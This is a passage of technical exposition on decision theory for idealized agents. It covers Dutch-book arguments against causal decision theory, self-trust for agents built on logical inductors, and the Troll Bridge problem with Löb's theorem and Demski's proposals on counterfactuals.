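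Some readers thought the agent might be right to change its mind, because while it considers an action, it knows it is taking that action. Demski replies that the agent is only supposing this and observes nothing between the two offers. Learning something could sometimes justify selling a bet at a loss, but if the agent will want to sell no matter what it learns, it should not have bought the bet.

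### A seller who predicts her customer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) avoids bets on the agent's own action. In its example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box she predicted the buyer would not buy. She is right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows all of this.

Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains $3 with probability 0.25, so on average he loses $1 − 0.25 · $3 = $0.25. An evidential buyer therefore declines. A causal buyer reasons that the seller can have predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains $3. His probabilities for the two boxes therefore add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/2. His causal expectation of the gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 · $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it, but he regrets the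 purchase as soon as he has paid.

To turn the expected loss into a certain one, the seller approaches him the day before and offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. He knows he will buy one of the boxes and can't commit himself to declining them. At this point he views the purchase as an outside observer would and expects to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

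Being unpredictable would protect the buyer only if he were completely unpredictable. If the seller is right only 51% of the time, she can still profit by putting between $2 and about $2.04 in each box instead of $3. Tossing a coin doesn't help him if she can see him do it and then empties the boxes. If he is a deterministic program and she has read his code, she can always predict his choice.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several ways to amend CDT:

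- Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help without randomness, because there is none. A buyer who expects to buy one box prefers the other, and a buyer who expects to decline thinks both are full.
- Choosing a whole policy on the first day avoids the $0.20 fee. It doesn't help a buyer who faces only the sale itself, with the prediction already made.
- A buyer who considers several probability distributions, and judges each box by the worst of them, declines. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

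Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends CDT in similar cases that include a safe option. He shows that CDT recommends the risky option only to a risk-neutral agent. A causal decision theorist can therefore either be risk-averse and play safe, or hold that risk aversion is irrational and reject the intuition that one should play safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, so the first reply changes their case, and under the second the buyer still loses money.

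Causal decision theorists can also point out that agents often disagree with their earlier selves. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a causal agent would pay to commit itself to taking one box, but afterwards it takes two. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that in Newcomb's problem the agent loses its influence over the box in between. Nothing comparable happens between the seller's two offers. The buyer's opinion changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

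*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion through the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. Halfers say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, and thirders say 1/3. The paper gives a Dutch book against causal thirders, adding to an earlier one against causal halfers. According to the paper, the fault lies with CDT, which lets the value of outcomes that the agent knows to be impossible influence its decision. The causal agent's 1/2 in matching pennies has the same source, since half of it comes from wins that never happen. There is also a Dutch book against evidential thirders in Sleeping Beauty, so evidential agents are safe there only if they are halfers.

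### Trusting one's own choices

An agent that can rewrite its program has to decide whether to trust its own future decisions. Eisenstat proved a theorem, which Appel wrote up, about when an agent built on a logical inductor will prefer its own choices to another rule's. The theorem assumes that, in the long run, the agent expects the same utility from "whatever action I select" as from the particular action it selects, even if someone has altered a limited number of its past actions.

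Given this assumption, the agent doesn't expect to gain by handing over a fixed number of steps to any rule that lists its actions in advance and computes them efficiently. It expects the same from its own choice as from the action it selects, and it selects an action whose expectation is at least as high as that of the rival rule's action. It then predicts that its later self will reason the same way about the next step. The assumption fails in the unfair game of matching pennies, where the causal agent expects 0 from whatever it selects and 1/2 from heads, so it expects to gain by handing over to a rule that always plays heads.

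The assumption holds if the counterfactual expectation C(a) equals the conditional expectation E[U | A=a] for every action the agent might take. If one action clearly looks best, the agent can predict that it will take it, and if several are tied, each has the same expectation as the choice in general. But Demski admits that the equality isn't necessary. The assumption also holds for an agent that can always predict its action, although some problems prevent this, such as one where the reward is lower the more strongly the agent expected the action it took. The assumption could also hold because the differences between the two expectations happen to cancel out.

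An agent that doesn't envy another rule's actions may also still want to become that rule, since a predictor may reward an agent for what its program would do in situations that never arise. Appel sketched a proof that covers self-replacement. The proof again assumes that the environment is fair and that "whatever I select" and the selected action have equal expectations, this time conditional ones. Exploration breaks the proof because an exploring agent doesn't always take the action it considers best. But without exploration, the conditional expectations the proof relies on can become nonsense.

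In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018), Appel uses agreement between counterfactual and conditional expectations to filter hypotheses. The agent plays chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight, against a copy of itself. If the agent accepts the hypothesis that the copy's move is independent of its own, it drives straight because the copy will probably swerve. The copy reasons the same way, so they sometimes crash.

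Appel filters hypotheses by comparing the utility each one predicts with the utility the agent should expect given that it acts on that hypothesis. The difference, multiplied by the probability that the agent will act on the hypothesis, must shrink to zero. A hypothesis that the agent hardly ever uses therefore passes automatically. For a finite set of hypotheses, Appel proves that the agent's average shortfall, compared with an agent that acts on the true hypothesis, also shrinks to zero, provided that the true hypothesis passes the filter and the agent can learn the relevant utilities.

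*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves results for updateless agents that use conditional expectations throughout. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Any policy that involves rewriting the agent then has the same value as one that leads to the same behaviour without rewriting, so an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

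Proving that an agent trusts itself requires a further assumption if the agent chooses one action at a time, because its choices may fail to coordinate. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and is told each time which attempt this is. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other attempt, it presses red on this one, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues first assume that such failures do not occur. They find this unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself then depends on a bold assumption that its decisions are good.

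### From two theories to three

By early 2019, Demski had come to think that his arguments seemed to favour updateless decision theory (UDT) over both causal and evidential decision theory. The Dutch book shows that a causal agent disagrees with its earlier self, but causal and evidential agents both do this in other problems. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he asks why one should object only to the disagreements that evidential agents avoid. An agent that never disagrees with its earlier plans is updateless.

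Demski also noticed how much the Bayes-net argument depended on its format. In those nets, an agent becomes certain of whatever it observes, so it can't suspect that it is a simulation inside a predictor. The transparent Newcomb problem requires that suspicion. Jessica Taylor had described a different format, in which the agent has no memory and may be unsure which of several instances of itself it is. Two common rules assign probabilities to being each instance. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives more weight to histories that contain more instances, while the self-sampling assumption (SSA) keeps each history's original probability and divides it equally among its instances. Taylor had shown that the best updateless policies are among those that CDT with SIA can follow, and Caspar Oesterheld had found a matching result for EDT with SSA. Demski summed this up as "CDT=EDT=UDT".

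Wei Dai objected that the three are not equal. He imagined a driver who comes to two identical exits and can't remember whether they have already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2. Suppose the driver's policy is always to leave. A driver using CDT with SIA concludes that they must be at the first exit. If they drove on just this once, they would still leave at the second exit and get 0, so the policy looks fine.

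EDT with SSA does better because it treats the choice at both exits as one. If the driver continues with probability c, the expected value is

(1 − c) · 1 + c(1 − c) · 0 + c² · 2 = 1 − c + 2c²

which is 1 for always leaving and 2 for always driving on. But EDT with SSA can't coordinate instances that observe different things. Dai thought that UDT probably could, although some cases would require it to choose the whole policy at once, as with the two buttons. He therefore ranked UDT above EDT with SSA, and EDT with SSA above CDT with SIA. Demski agreed and corrected the essay.

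He later withdrew his support for this direction. In the 2020 version of the betting argument, he returned to the narrower claim that counterfactual and conditional expectations should agree, and left the harder problems to updateless choice. Some theories, including timeless decision theory, the forerunner of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, use logical counterfactuals to justify taking one box. An unfortunate consequence of his argument, in his view, is that if the predictor is good but knows less than the agent does about what the agent will choose, an agent following such a theory must either take both boxes or accept the bookmaker's bets.

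## Can a proof about the agent's own choice mislead it?

According to the betting argument, an agent should match its counterfactual expectations to its conditional ones, which is poor advice if the conditional ones are wrong. Sam Eisenstat found a decision problem where they seem to be badly wrong, and Demski presents it as a story in *Troll Bridge* (2019). An agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it doesn't cross. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. In the first version, crossing for a dumb reason means crossing while the agent's own logic is inconsistent, meaning that the logic proves a contradiction.

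The bridge should be safe, because the agent uses a logic that nearly every mathematician thinks is consistent. Yet the agent proves that it will get −10 if it crosses, so it does not cross.

### Löb's theorem

The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program returns and what PA itself can prove. The notation □X means "PA proves X".

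By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem is a close relative. One might expect PA to prove □X → X ("if PA proves X, then X is true") for every sentence X, since we trust PA to prove only truths. According to Löb's theorem, it does this only for sentences it can prove anyway:

if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

To see why, suppose that PA proves □X → X, and add "X is false" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA does not prove X. Adding "X is false" to PA produces a contradiction only if PA proves X, so the enlarged system also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot do that, so the enlarged system is inconsistent, which means that PA proves X.

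This means that to prove X, it is enough to show that X would be true if there were a proof of it.

### The proof that the bridge will blow up

The agent knows its own program and the troll's rule. It searches for proofs in PA of sentences like "if I cross, I get 10", then takes the action with the highest utility it can prove, staying if there is a tie. PA easily proves that staying yields 0. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be carried out inside PA:

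1. Suppose that PA proves B.
2. Suppose that the agent crosses anyway.
3. Since staying provably yields 0, the agent must have found a proof that crossing yields 10.
4. PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10 and also that it yields 10. Both can hold only if the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that it doesn't cross.
5. PA can also verify that the proof in step 3 exists and that the agent's program crosses when it finds such a proof. So PA proves that the agent crosses, and PA is inconsistent.
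6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. Given step 1, then, the agent gets −10 if it crosses, which is what B asserts. PA has proved □B → B.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent finds this proof, compares −10 for crossing with 0 for staying, and stays. Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while supposing that the agent crosses. A reader pointed out that the theorem isn't generally valid under a supposition, but the order of steps above avoids that problem.

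Everything the agent proves here is true. Because the agent doesn't cross, "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" is also true. But the agent can prove only the sentence that discourages crossing, and it treats that sentence as an estimate of what crossing would bring.

Demski objects to this agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. The agent reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't blame it for staying, since it acts only on proofs. It can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe.

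*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives Eisenstat's original example, which has two actions and no troll. The first action pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and the second always pays 5. Eisenstat was testing Garrabrant's conjecture that proof length can identify the right counterfactual. Roughly, if "the first action yields 0" has a short proof, and any proof that it yields something else is much longer, then the agent would get 0 by taking it. Eisenstat's agent searches for proofs up to some length n. The length of the proof that the first action yields 0 grows only logarithmically with n. Any proof that it yields 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and take the first action. The conjecture therefore implies that the first action would yield 0, although PA is presumably consistent, in which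 case it would yield 10.

He located the fault in the step corresponding to step 3 above, which infers from the action that the proof search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this reasoning runs from effect to cause. Pearl's do-operator blocks such inferences, but Eisenstat notes that we don't yet have a good equivalent for logic.

### Agents that can take a calculated risk

Probabilities seem to offer a way out. If q is the agent's probability that its logic is inconsistent, crossing should be worth

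(1 − q) · 10 + q · (−10) = 10 − 20q

which is positive whenever q is below one half. There is also a precedent. Demski and colleagues recount that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for agents that had to prove their future selves would act well, and that Stuart Armstrong noticed that agents reasoning probabilistically avoid them. Such agents don't avoid Troll Bridge, at least if they choose by conditional expectation.

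Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to anything PA proves and probability 0 to anything PA refutes. The agent follows the chicken rule, crossing if P(cross) = 0 and staying if P(stay) = 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stays if the two expectations are equal. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent gives a positive probability to everything PA doesn't refute, the agent can cross for that reason only if PA is inconsistent, since PA would have to prove that the agent stays even though it crosses.

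Suppose again that PA proves B and that the agent crosses. The sentence "the agent crosses and does not get −10" then has probability 0. If P(cross) is positive,

P(U=−10 | cross) = P(cross and U=−10) / P(cross) = 1

so E[U | A=cross] = −10, and the agent would have stayed. It crossed, so P(cross) must be 0 and the chicken rule must have applied. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. PA has again proved □B → B, and Löb's theorem supplies B. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing is now −10 without any supposition.

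The argument uses conditioning only in that equation. By the ratio formula, a proof of "if I cross, I get −10" forces the conditional expectation to be −10, no matter how the agent found the proof.

The probability q does not affect the result. With q at one in a million, the earlier calculation gives crossing an expected value of 9.99998, but the agent assigns it −10. Demski points out that the agent would refuse even if the explosion's payoff were only −0.000001. A gambler facing that smaller loss would cross unless q exceeded about 0.9999999.

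The agent may still be confident that its logic is consistent. But it assigns zero probability to crossing safely, so it must consider crossing no more likely than the fault that would set off the troll. If it is confident in its logic, it is therefore also confident that it will stay. The cosmic-ray agent also treated an action as a sign of its own malfunction, but that link was part of the example, while this agent derives the link from its own decision rule.

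Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". The inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, as a hidden defect that would both make the agent act and cause the harm. Demski has defended evidential reasoning against many other counterexamples, but he says those defences fail here. Knowing its own motives doesn't help the agent, because the proof depends on the agent knowing its own program. The correlation also wouldn't disappear if everyone chose by conditional expectation, because choosing that way produces it.

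### Crossing safely and then stopping

The argument also applies to an agent that explores, even though one that had crossed a few times would presumably notice that the bridge held. Exploration, like the chicken rule, makes an agent do things it has no good reason to do, so Demski has the troll blow up exploratory crossings too. If an agent that explores has a proof of B and crosses, it must be exploring or following the chicken rule. The bridge blows up in either case, as the argument requires.

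He also states, without proving it, that an exploring agent built on a logical inductor will eventually refuse to cross. The agent might cross for a long time, getting 10 whenever it crosses on purpose, until it finds the proof and stops. Its past successes don't prevent this, because the proof also covers the next crossing.

This claim is less secure than the results for idealized agents. A reader asked what "provable" means for an agent that has seen only finitely many proofs. If it means provable in PA, the agent may cross because it hasn't found the proof yet. If it means provable by the agent's own limited search, Löb's theorem doesn't directly apply. Demski answered that a version of the theorem exists for limited searches, though using it here requires further assumptions.

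The chicken rule exposes these agents to the troll, but they can't simply drop it, because it protects them from the kind of proof that made an agent settle for $5.

### An agent that doesn't condition

Suppose an agent chooses by counterfactual expectations that it doesn't calculate from its conditional ones, and it values crossing at 10 and staying at 0. If PA proved B and the agent crossed, nothing would follow about its logic or the chicken rule, since it might have crossed just because 10 is more than 0. In that case the bridge would hold. PA therefore can't derive B from □B by this route, so Löb's theorem can't be applied, and the agent crosses and gets 10.

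Eisenstat therefore presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, in a broad sense that includes any theory with its own counterfactuals. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski writes that he resisted this for a long time because he didn't see where the correct logical counterfactuals would come from. The example above gives the agent a value of 10 for crossing without deriving it. An agent free to hold any counterfactual expectations could hold ones that lose money to the bookmaker, so Demski looks for a rule that makes counterfactual and conditional expectations agree in practice without calculating one from the other.

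### Is staying a mistake?

One reader of *Troll Bridge* thought the first agent's reasoning sounded sane in ordinary language. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would mean it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so the bridge would blow up and it should not cross.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by first putting the queen in danger. But the player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen, and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves, so the move will fail. This reasoning gets the order wrong, because the player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it is a poor player's move.

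The reader answered that a player whose skill varies from day to day is right to be wary of moves that appeal to bad players. Demski conceded this and now objected only to circular reasoning, in which the player's only reason to think a move is bad is that making it would show bad play. He allowed that the proof-based agent might not be circular in this way, because it never takes unproved risks and so has an independent reason to stay. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, since it could cross as a calculated risk. It is certain of disaster only because of a proof that depends on its accepting that proof.

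Another reader compared the agent to someone who sees a ball both stop and keep rolling. That would contradict arithmetic, so in a sense the ball "controls" whether arithmetic is consistent. An agent that does what its program rules out would have the same control. Demski objected that the agent expects an explosion because it expects one, and that it does worse as a result. He didn't find the idea of controlling arithmetic's consistency absurd in itself.

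A third reader suggested that the agent's conclusion is right for an outside observer, not for the agent. An engineer who knows the program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. But the agent is still choosing and hasn't observed itself crossing. This matches Eisenstat's diagnosis and identifies the distinctive feature of conditioning, which evaluates a possible action as if the agent had just observed itself taking it.

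### Is the troll unfair?

Some defenders of proof-based agents accept that the agent controls whether PA is consistent, and conclude that the problem is unfair. This objection is weak against the first version, where the payoffs depend only on whether the agent crosses and on a fact of arithmetic, so a one-line program that always crosses gets 10. It is stronger against the later versions, where the troll responds to why the agent crossed. Demski also adapts the troll to the agent. When a reader pointed out that the first proof depends on what the program does by default, Demski proposed a troll that also blows up the bridge if the agent crosses by default.

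Another reader argued that this approach could defeat any agent. Suppose crossing for a bad reason means crossing despite a proof that crossing yields −10. The same argument from Löb's theorem then works against an agent with any kind of counterfactuals, as long as it expects more than −10 from staying. Demski replied that this definition assumes the point in dispute, which is whether a proof about an action should determine the action's value. In Demski's view, the troll should punish only reasons that supporters of the theory being tested would themselves call bad.

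In his 2021 essay, he gives two tests for distinguishing Troll Bridge from a problem that merely punishes exploration. The first is whether crossing is impossible regardless of the agent's starting beliefs. Take a simple reinforcement learner that doesn't reason logically, and a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses to explore. A learner that starts with a low estimate for crossing gets −10 each time it tries, and never learns to cross. But a learner that starts with a high estimate crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. This problem fails the first test because the outcome depends on the learner's starting beliefs.

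A stricter troll could also blow up the bridge whenever a crossing isn't backed by a record of successful crossings. No learner could then cross safely, since none could begin such a record. This version passes the first test but fails the second, because the agent no longer seems to have a way out. A learner that stays off this bridge is behaving sensibly, since every crossing it has tried has failed.

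In Demski's view, Troll Bridge passes both tests. The agent refuses to cross whatever probability it assigns to inconsistency, yet it seems the agent could cross safely. The second test depends on that impression, and anyone who thinks the agent is right to stay will probably not share it.

### Believing proofs a little less

The agent would cross if it never thought about the proof. A reader suggested giving it an extra action, "stop thinking about this", which it would choose by ordinary evidential reasoning when a line of thought looked dangerous. Demski objected that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its thoughts about any problem are still unreliable. If it wrongly judged a line of thought harmful, it would also have no way to correct the mistake. The reader suggested instead letting the agent erase conclusions it regretted reaching. But erasing wouldn't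 help if someone punished every action except one, and only if the agent discovered the scheme. After erasing the discovery, the agent would still face punishment but no longer know which action avoids it.

Alex Appel's *Passing Troll Bridge* shows more precisely how to weaken the influence of proofs. Crossing yields 1, staying yields 0.5, and crossing to explore yields 0. Appel found that a standard logical inductor has a loophole that appears to let the argument from Löb's theorem go through. Once PA has proved a sentence, a trader can't lose by betting on it, so the usual budget rules allow bets of any size. However much money backs the view that crossing is good, a small trader can buy an enormous number of shares in the proved sentence and outweigh everyone else. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore make the agent stay, as the argument requires. Appel adds that the loophole undermines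 the claim that different inductors can settle on different bills in the five-and-ten problem, because a small trader could use a proof about the $10 in the same way.

To fix this, Appel limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once, according to its wealth. He then adds a rich trader called the enforcer. It buys bets that crossing will pay off whenever their price falls below 51 cents, and it commits its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. While the enforcer's money lasts, the agent expects more than 0.505 from crossing. The agent's expectation for staying eventually remains within 0.005 of 0.5, so it crosses. The enforcer tends to make money because its bets pay off except when the agent is exploring. A trader that bet on a proof of disaster could no longer overwhelm the enforcer, so such a proof wouldn't change the agent's choice, and the argument from Löb's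 theorem fails.

The result assumes that news about explosions doesn't arrive sooner than news about safe crossings. It also needs a theorem about gamblers with unequal bankrolls that Appel was confident of but hadn't proved. The modified market is no longer a logical inductor, because its prices approach proved facts so slowly that some efficient traders can exploit it without limit, but Appel says every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds for it. He calls the construction hacky and expects that a real solution wouldn't use exploration.

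Demski objects that an agent of this kind crosses only because its beliefs are slightly worse than they could be. By every standard for judging beliefs, it should follow proofs more closely, since it loses money by following them loosely. But if it did, it would stop crossing. He wants a reason for letting the agent follow proofs loosely here, other than that it does better that way.

### Learning without logic

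Some learning methods aren't required to respect proofs, and it isn't clear how to construct a version of Troll Bridge for them. Vanessa Kosoy works on infra-Bayesianism, the approach behind the agents that sought the best guaranteed result in Newcomb's problem. In the discussion of Demski's 2021 essay, she asked for a specific toy problem in which such an agent would fail because it didn't respect logic. Demski had none and said he wasn't claiming that one existed. He thought it quite plausible that these learners would handle Troll Bridge by discarding any hypothesis that did badly on it.

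Such a learner can guarantee a limit on its regret, which is how far its reward falls short of the best available policy's. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* later extended one of the most general theories of such limits to infra-Bayesian learners. These limits apply to the agent's reward and don't require it to reason about its own choice in any particular way.

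Kosoy also questioned the standard behind logical induction. She asked why it should matter that traders could exploit an agent's beliefs if nobody in its environment can make those trades. In her view, the point of good beliefs is to support good decisions. If she is right, the slack in Appel's market needs no further justification as long as the agent crosses. Demski accepted that this was a weakness of betting arguments but still valued them because they lead to properties that seem attractive for other reasons.

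He also doubted that a learner's success would settle the question about counterfactuals. A very capable learner would presumably come to reason logically internally, even if its training method did not involve proofs, and a bound on regret would not explain how that reasoning gets past the troll.

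## Can the two expectations agree without being the same calculation?

According to the betting argument, an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, but an agent that calculates the first from the second refuses to cross a safe bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes that the two should match in situations the agent actually encounters but may differ inside a proof about a hypothetical situation. He presented this in 2021 as unfinished work, with less confidence than usual because he hadn't built a detailed theory.

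### Supposing and learning

Demski's position combines two views of counterfactuals, neither of which he accepts as it stands. According to the inferential theory, which he takes to be the intuition behind EDT, an agent should suppose an action the same way it would add information to what it knows. A Bayesian agent updates on the action, while a proof-based agent adds the action as an axiom and looks at what it can now prove. Demski thinks almost any version of this theory will fail at Troll Bridge, because an agent that supposes an action this way has to accept whatever it has proved about that action.

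The subjective theory, which he learned from Eisenstat, compares counterfactuals to probabilities. The axioms of probability don't settle how likely it is to rain tomorrow. They only rule out incoherent combinations, such as a 70% chance of rain and a 70% chance of no rain. Someone who began by looking for the objectively correct belief about every situation might never have found the axioms. On this view, searching for the correct logical counterfactuals is a similar mistake, and one should instead look for the few rules that all rational counterfactuals obey and accept that agents may differ about the rest. An agent could then still expect 10 from crossing after proving that crossing leads to an explosion, unless one of the rules forbade it.

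### How many rules?

Demski first describes a version with very few rules, which he calls permissive CDT. It adds a new kind of sentence to the agent's language, C(A|B), meaning "if B were true, A would be true". A and B can be any sentences. The basic axiom is

C(A|B) and B together imply A.

If an agent believes it would find $10 by taking one box, and it takes one box, it must either find $10 or give up the belief. It can therefore test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action. The axiom doesn't constrain counterfactuals about actions the agent doesn't take.

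Gibbard and Harper's lemma also requires the converse, that C(A|B) is true whenever A and B are both true. This follows if, in every case, exactly one of C(A|B) and C(not A|B) is true. Demski sees the appeal of this assumption, but he worries that too many such rules would leave an agent unable to suppose an action it knows it won't take.

Permissive CDT can include further axioms as long as they still allow an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It has no chicken rule and no forced exploration. The agent takes the action with the highest counterfactual expectation, including the value of anything it might learn. It will experiment when the information seems worth more than what it gives up to get it, and it can avoid pressing a button that it thinks might destroy the world. Demski expected that a proof that such an agent learns well would require assuming that the environment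 contains no traps like the button, and probably no Newcomb-like problems either.

Demski rejects permissive CDT because its rules allow the two expectations to differ, which is the gap the bookmaker exploited. Eisenstat favoured a theory of this kind for some time but eventually accepted Demski's argument.

Demski's own proposal, restrictive counterfactual decision theory, would add enough constraints to make the counterfactual expectations approach the conditional ones as the agent gains experience, at least where it gets good feedback. The constraints must still allow the two to differ sometimes. In particular, a proof of "if B, then A" must not determine C(A|B), because an agent whose counterfactual expectations had to follow such proofs would fail at Troll Bridge just as EDT does. Demski doesn't say what the constraints are.

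### Why the agent can cross

To show that this is possible, Demski describes an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. A proof that crossing yields −10 would lower the conditional expectation to −10, but the counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. The agent could then still cross for a good reason, which blocks the argument from Löb's theorem. Without such a proof, the conditional expectation can also be 10. The two expectations would differ only if PA proved that crossing yields −10, which it never does if it is consistent, so the bookmaker never finds a difference to exploit.

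A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent's two expectations differ. The hypothetical disagreement would then cause an explosion, and the argument would work again. Demski replies that this troll punishes anyone who doesn't choose as EDT does. EDT agents don't cross either, so nobody can cross safely, and staying no longer looks like a mistake.

### Two traders in Newcomb's problem

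The agent in that example has matching expectations because Demski stipulates them. To see whether an agent could learn to have them, he considers repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box, and $10 in the large one if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. The agent uses a logical inductor that also sets prices for counterfactual sentences. Let p be the price of "the agent takes one box". One trader recognises only physical causes, so it treats the contents of the box as fixed:

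C(one box) = 10p

C(both boxes) = 10p + 1

The other trader treats the prediction as a logical consequence of what the agent's program does:

C(one box) = 10

C(both boxes) = 1

The physical trader starts with most of the money, so the market's prices are close to that trader's estimates. In rounds where the agent clearly favours one action, the traders disagree little about the outcome that will be observed. For example, if the agent is sure to take both boxes, p is about 0 and both traders expect two-boxing to yield 1. They still disagree about one-boxing, but the agent doesn't do it.

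The interesting rounds are those where the two actions look almost equally good once the agent counts the value of experimenting. Suppose p is 1/2. The physical trader estimates 5 for one box and 6 for both, while the logical trader estimates 10 and 1. The logical trader will be right about whichever action the agent takes, so it seems this trader should make money.

Suppose the logical trader buys one share in the payoff of one-boxing at 5 and sells one share in the payoff of taking both boxes at 6. It breaks even whichever action the agent takes. If the agent takes one box and gets 10, the first share rises to 10 and the logical trader gains 5. But the market still prices the second share after the action. The physical trader now knows that the large box was full, so it estimates that taking both would have brought 11. Because it still dominates the market, the second share rises from 6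 to 11 and the logical trader loses 5. If the agent takes both boxes instead, the logical trader gains 5 on the second share and loses 5 on the first, because the estimated payoff of one-boxing falls to 0.

The same thing happens at any value of p if the two stakes are equal. Unequal stakes add risk but no average profit if p is accurate, because each current price is the average of the prices it could move to, weighted by their probabilities. For example, the current price for one-boxing is p · 10 + (1 − p) · 0 = 10p. With ordinary conditional bets, the bet about the untaken action would lapse, and the logical trader would gain 5 in each of these rounds.

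Demski wanted to show that the physical trader would lose out, but he couldn't. He didn't prove that it would survive either. In the discussion, a reader pointed out that no observation settles a share in the payoff of an untaken action, so its price could lie anywhere between what the two traders would accept. At some of those prices, the logical trader would come out ahead. Demski answered that the physical trader would largely set the prices at which the logical trader had to deal, but he said it would be great if the reader were right.

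Eisenstat once defended the physical trader's estimates. An agent that believes them one-boxes only as an experiment. It could suspect that the predictor fills the box for experimenters but would leave it empty for anyone who one-boxed for the money, and no experiment could refute that suspicion. Demski accepts that learning is impossible in such a world. He doubts that this justifies a learning rule that lets the physical trader dominate forever, since an agent should be able to learn what its options are worth by trying them.

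### Bets that lapse

One possible repair is to find further axioms that let the logical trader win without making the agent fail at Troll Bridge. Another is to use bets that lapse when the agent doesn't take the action. The usual way to build a bet on A given B is to bet on "A and B" and add a hedge that returns the stake if B is false. But the price of such a bet has to reflect any proof of "if B, then A", so the agent fails at Troll Bridge again.

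Demski suggests an indivisible contract instead, which pays if A and B are both true and returns the stake if B is false. Since nobody can trade the parts separately, a proof wouldn't automatically change the price. A trader who trusted a proof of disaster could buy the contract, but would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up. Demski admits this sounds like "a huge hack".

Demski's contract would also require abandoning the formula P(A and B)/P(B) for conditional probability. Some philosophers reject that formula as a definition, partly so that they can condition on events with probability zero. As far as Demski knows, they still accept it wherever P(B) is positive, and his contract would violate it even there. The agent would probably need the chicken rule again, because contracts that always lapse provide no evidence. The rule needn't make the bridge explode, since an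 agent that crossed might have done so because the contracts favoured crossing rather than because of the rule.

An earlier construction by Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, has a similar feature. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) Each trader receives a possible action and predicts what would follow from it. The market scores traders only on their predictions for the action the agent actually took. The logical trader should do well, because its predictions for that action are always right. But a trader can still make baseless predictions about the other actions without being penalized, like the rich trader in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, and Benson-Tilsen expected the scheme to have this problem.

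Demski hopes that the agent will gather the missing evidence out of curiosity. If its two expectations for crossing kept disagreeing, an agent that cared enough about the future would keep crossing to find out which was right. This works only if the agent isn't worried about traps. A human supervisor could also correct counterfactual expectations that looked badly wrong, including those for actions the agent never took. But the supervisor couldn't do this for every decision, and Demski notes that people aren't good at estimating the total utility of an action.

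### Falling back into the trap

A reader of the essay asked how an agent should work out its counterfactuals, since giving it an unshakeable belief that crossing is worth 10 isn't much of a theory. Suppose the agent uses a system of reasoning, X, that is separate from PA. The troll can then blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X can examine the agent's program and draw inferences much as PA does, the same argument works with X in place of PA. X proves that crossing would yield −10, so the agent stays. To avoid this, X has to lack some form of inference that PA has. The reader thought that if we knew which form of inference that was, we could use a single logic without it instead of two systems.

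Demski agreed that X has to be very weak, which suits the subjective theory. He also took seriously the worry that a system could start weak and become stronger. A learner with no built-in logic seems to have no trouble with the troll, but it becomes vulnerable if experience leads it to rely heavily on something like PA. He thought an unfortunate initial distribution of wealth among the traders could have the same effect in his own proposal.

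The proposal therefore allows a rational agent to cross but doesn't require it to. Demski wanted to show that refusing to cross is irrational but had no way to. Still, an agent that crosses with some initial beliefs and not others is an improvement on one that always refuses.

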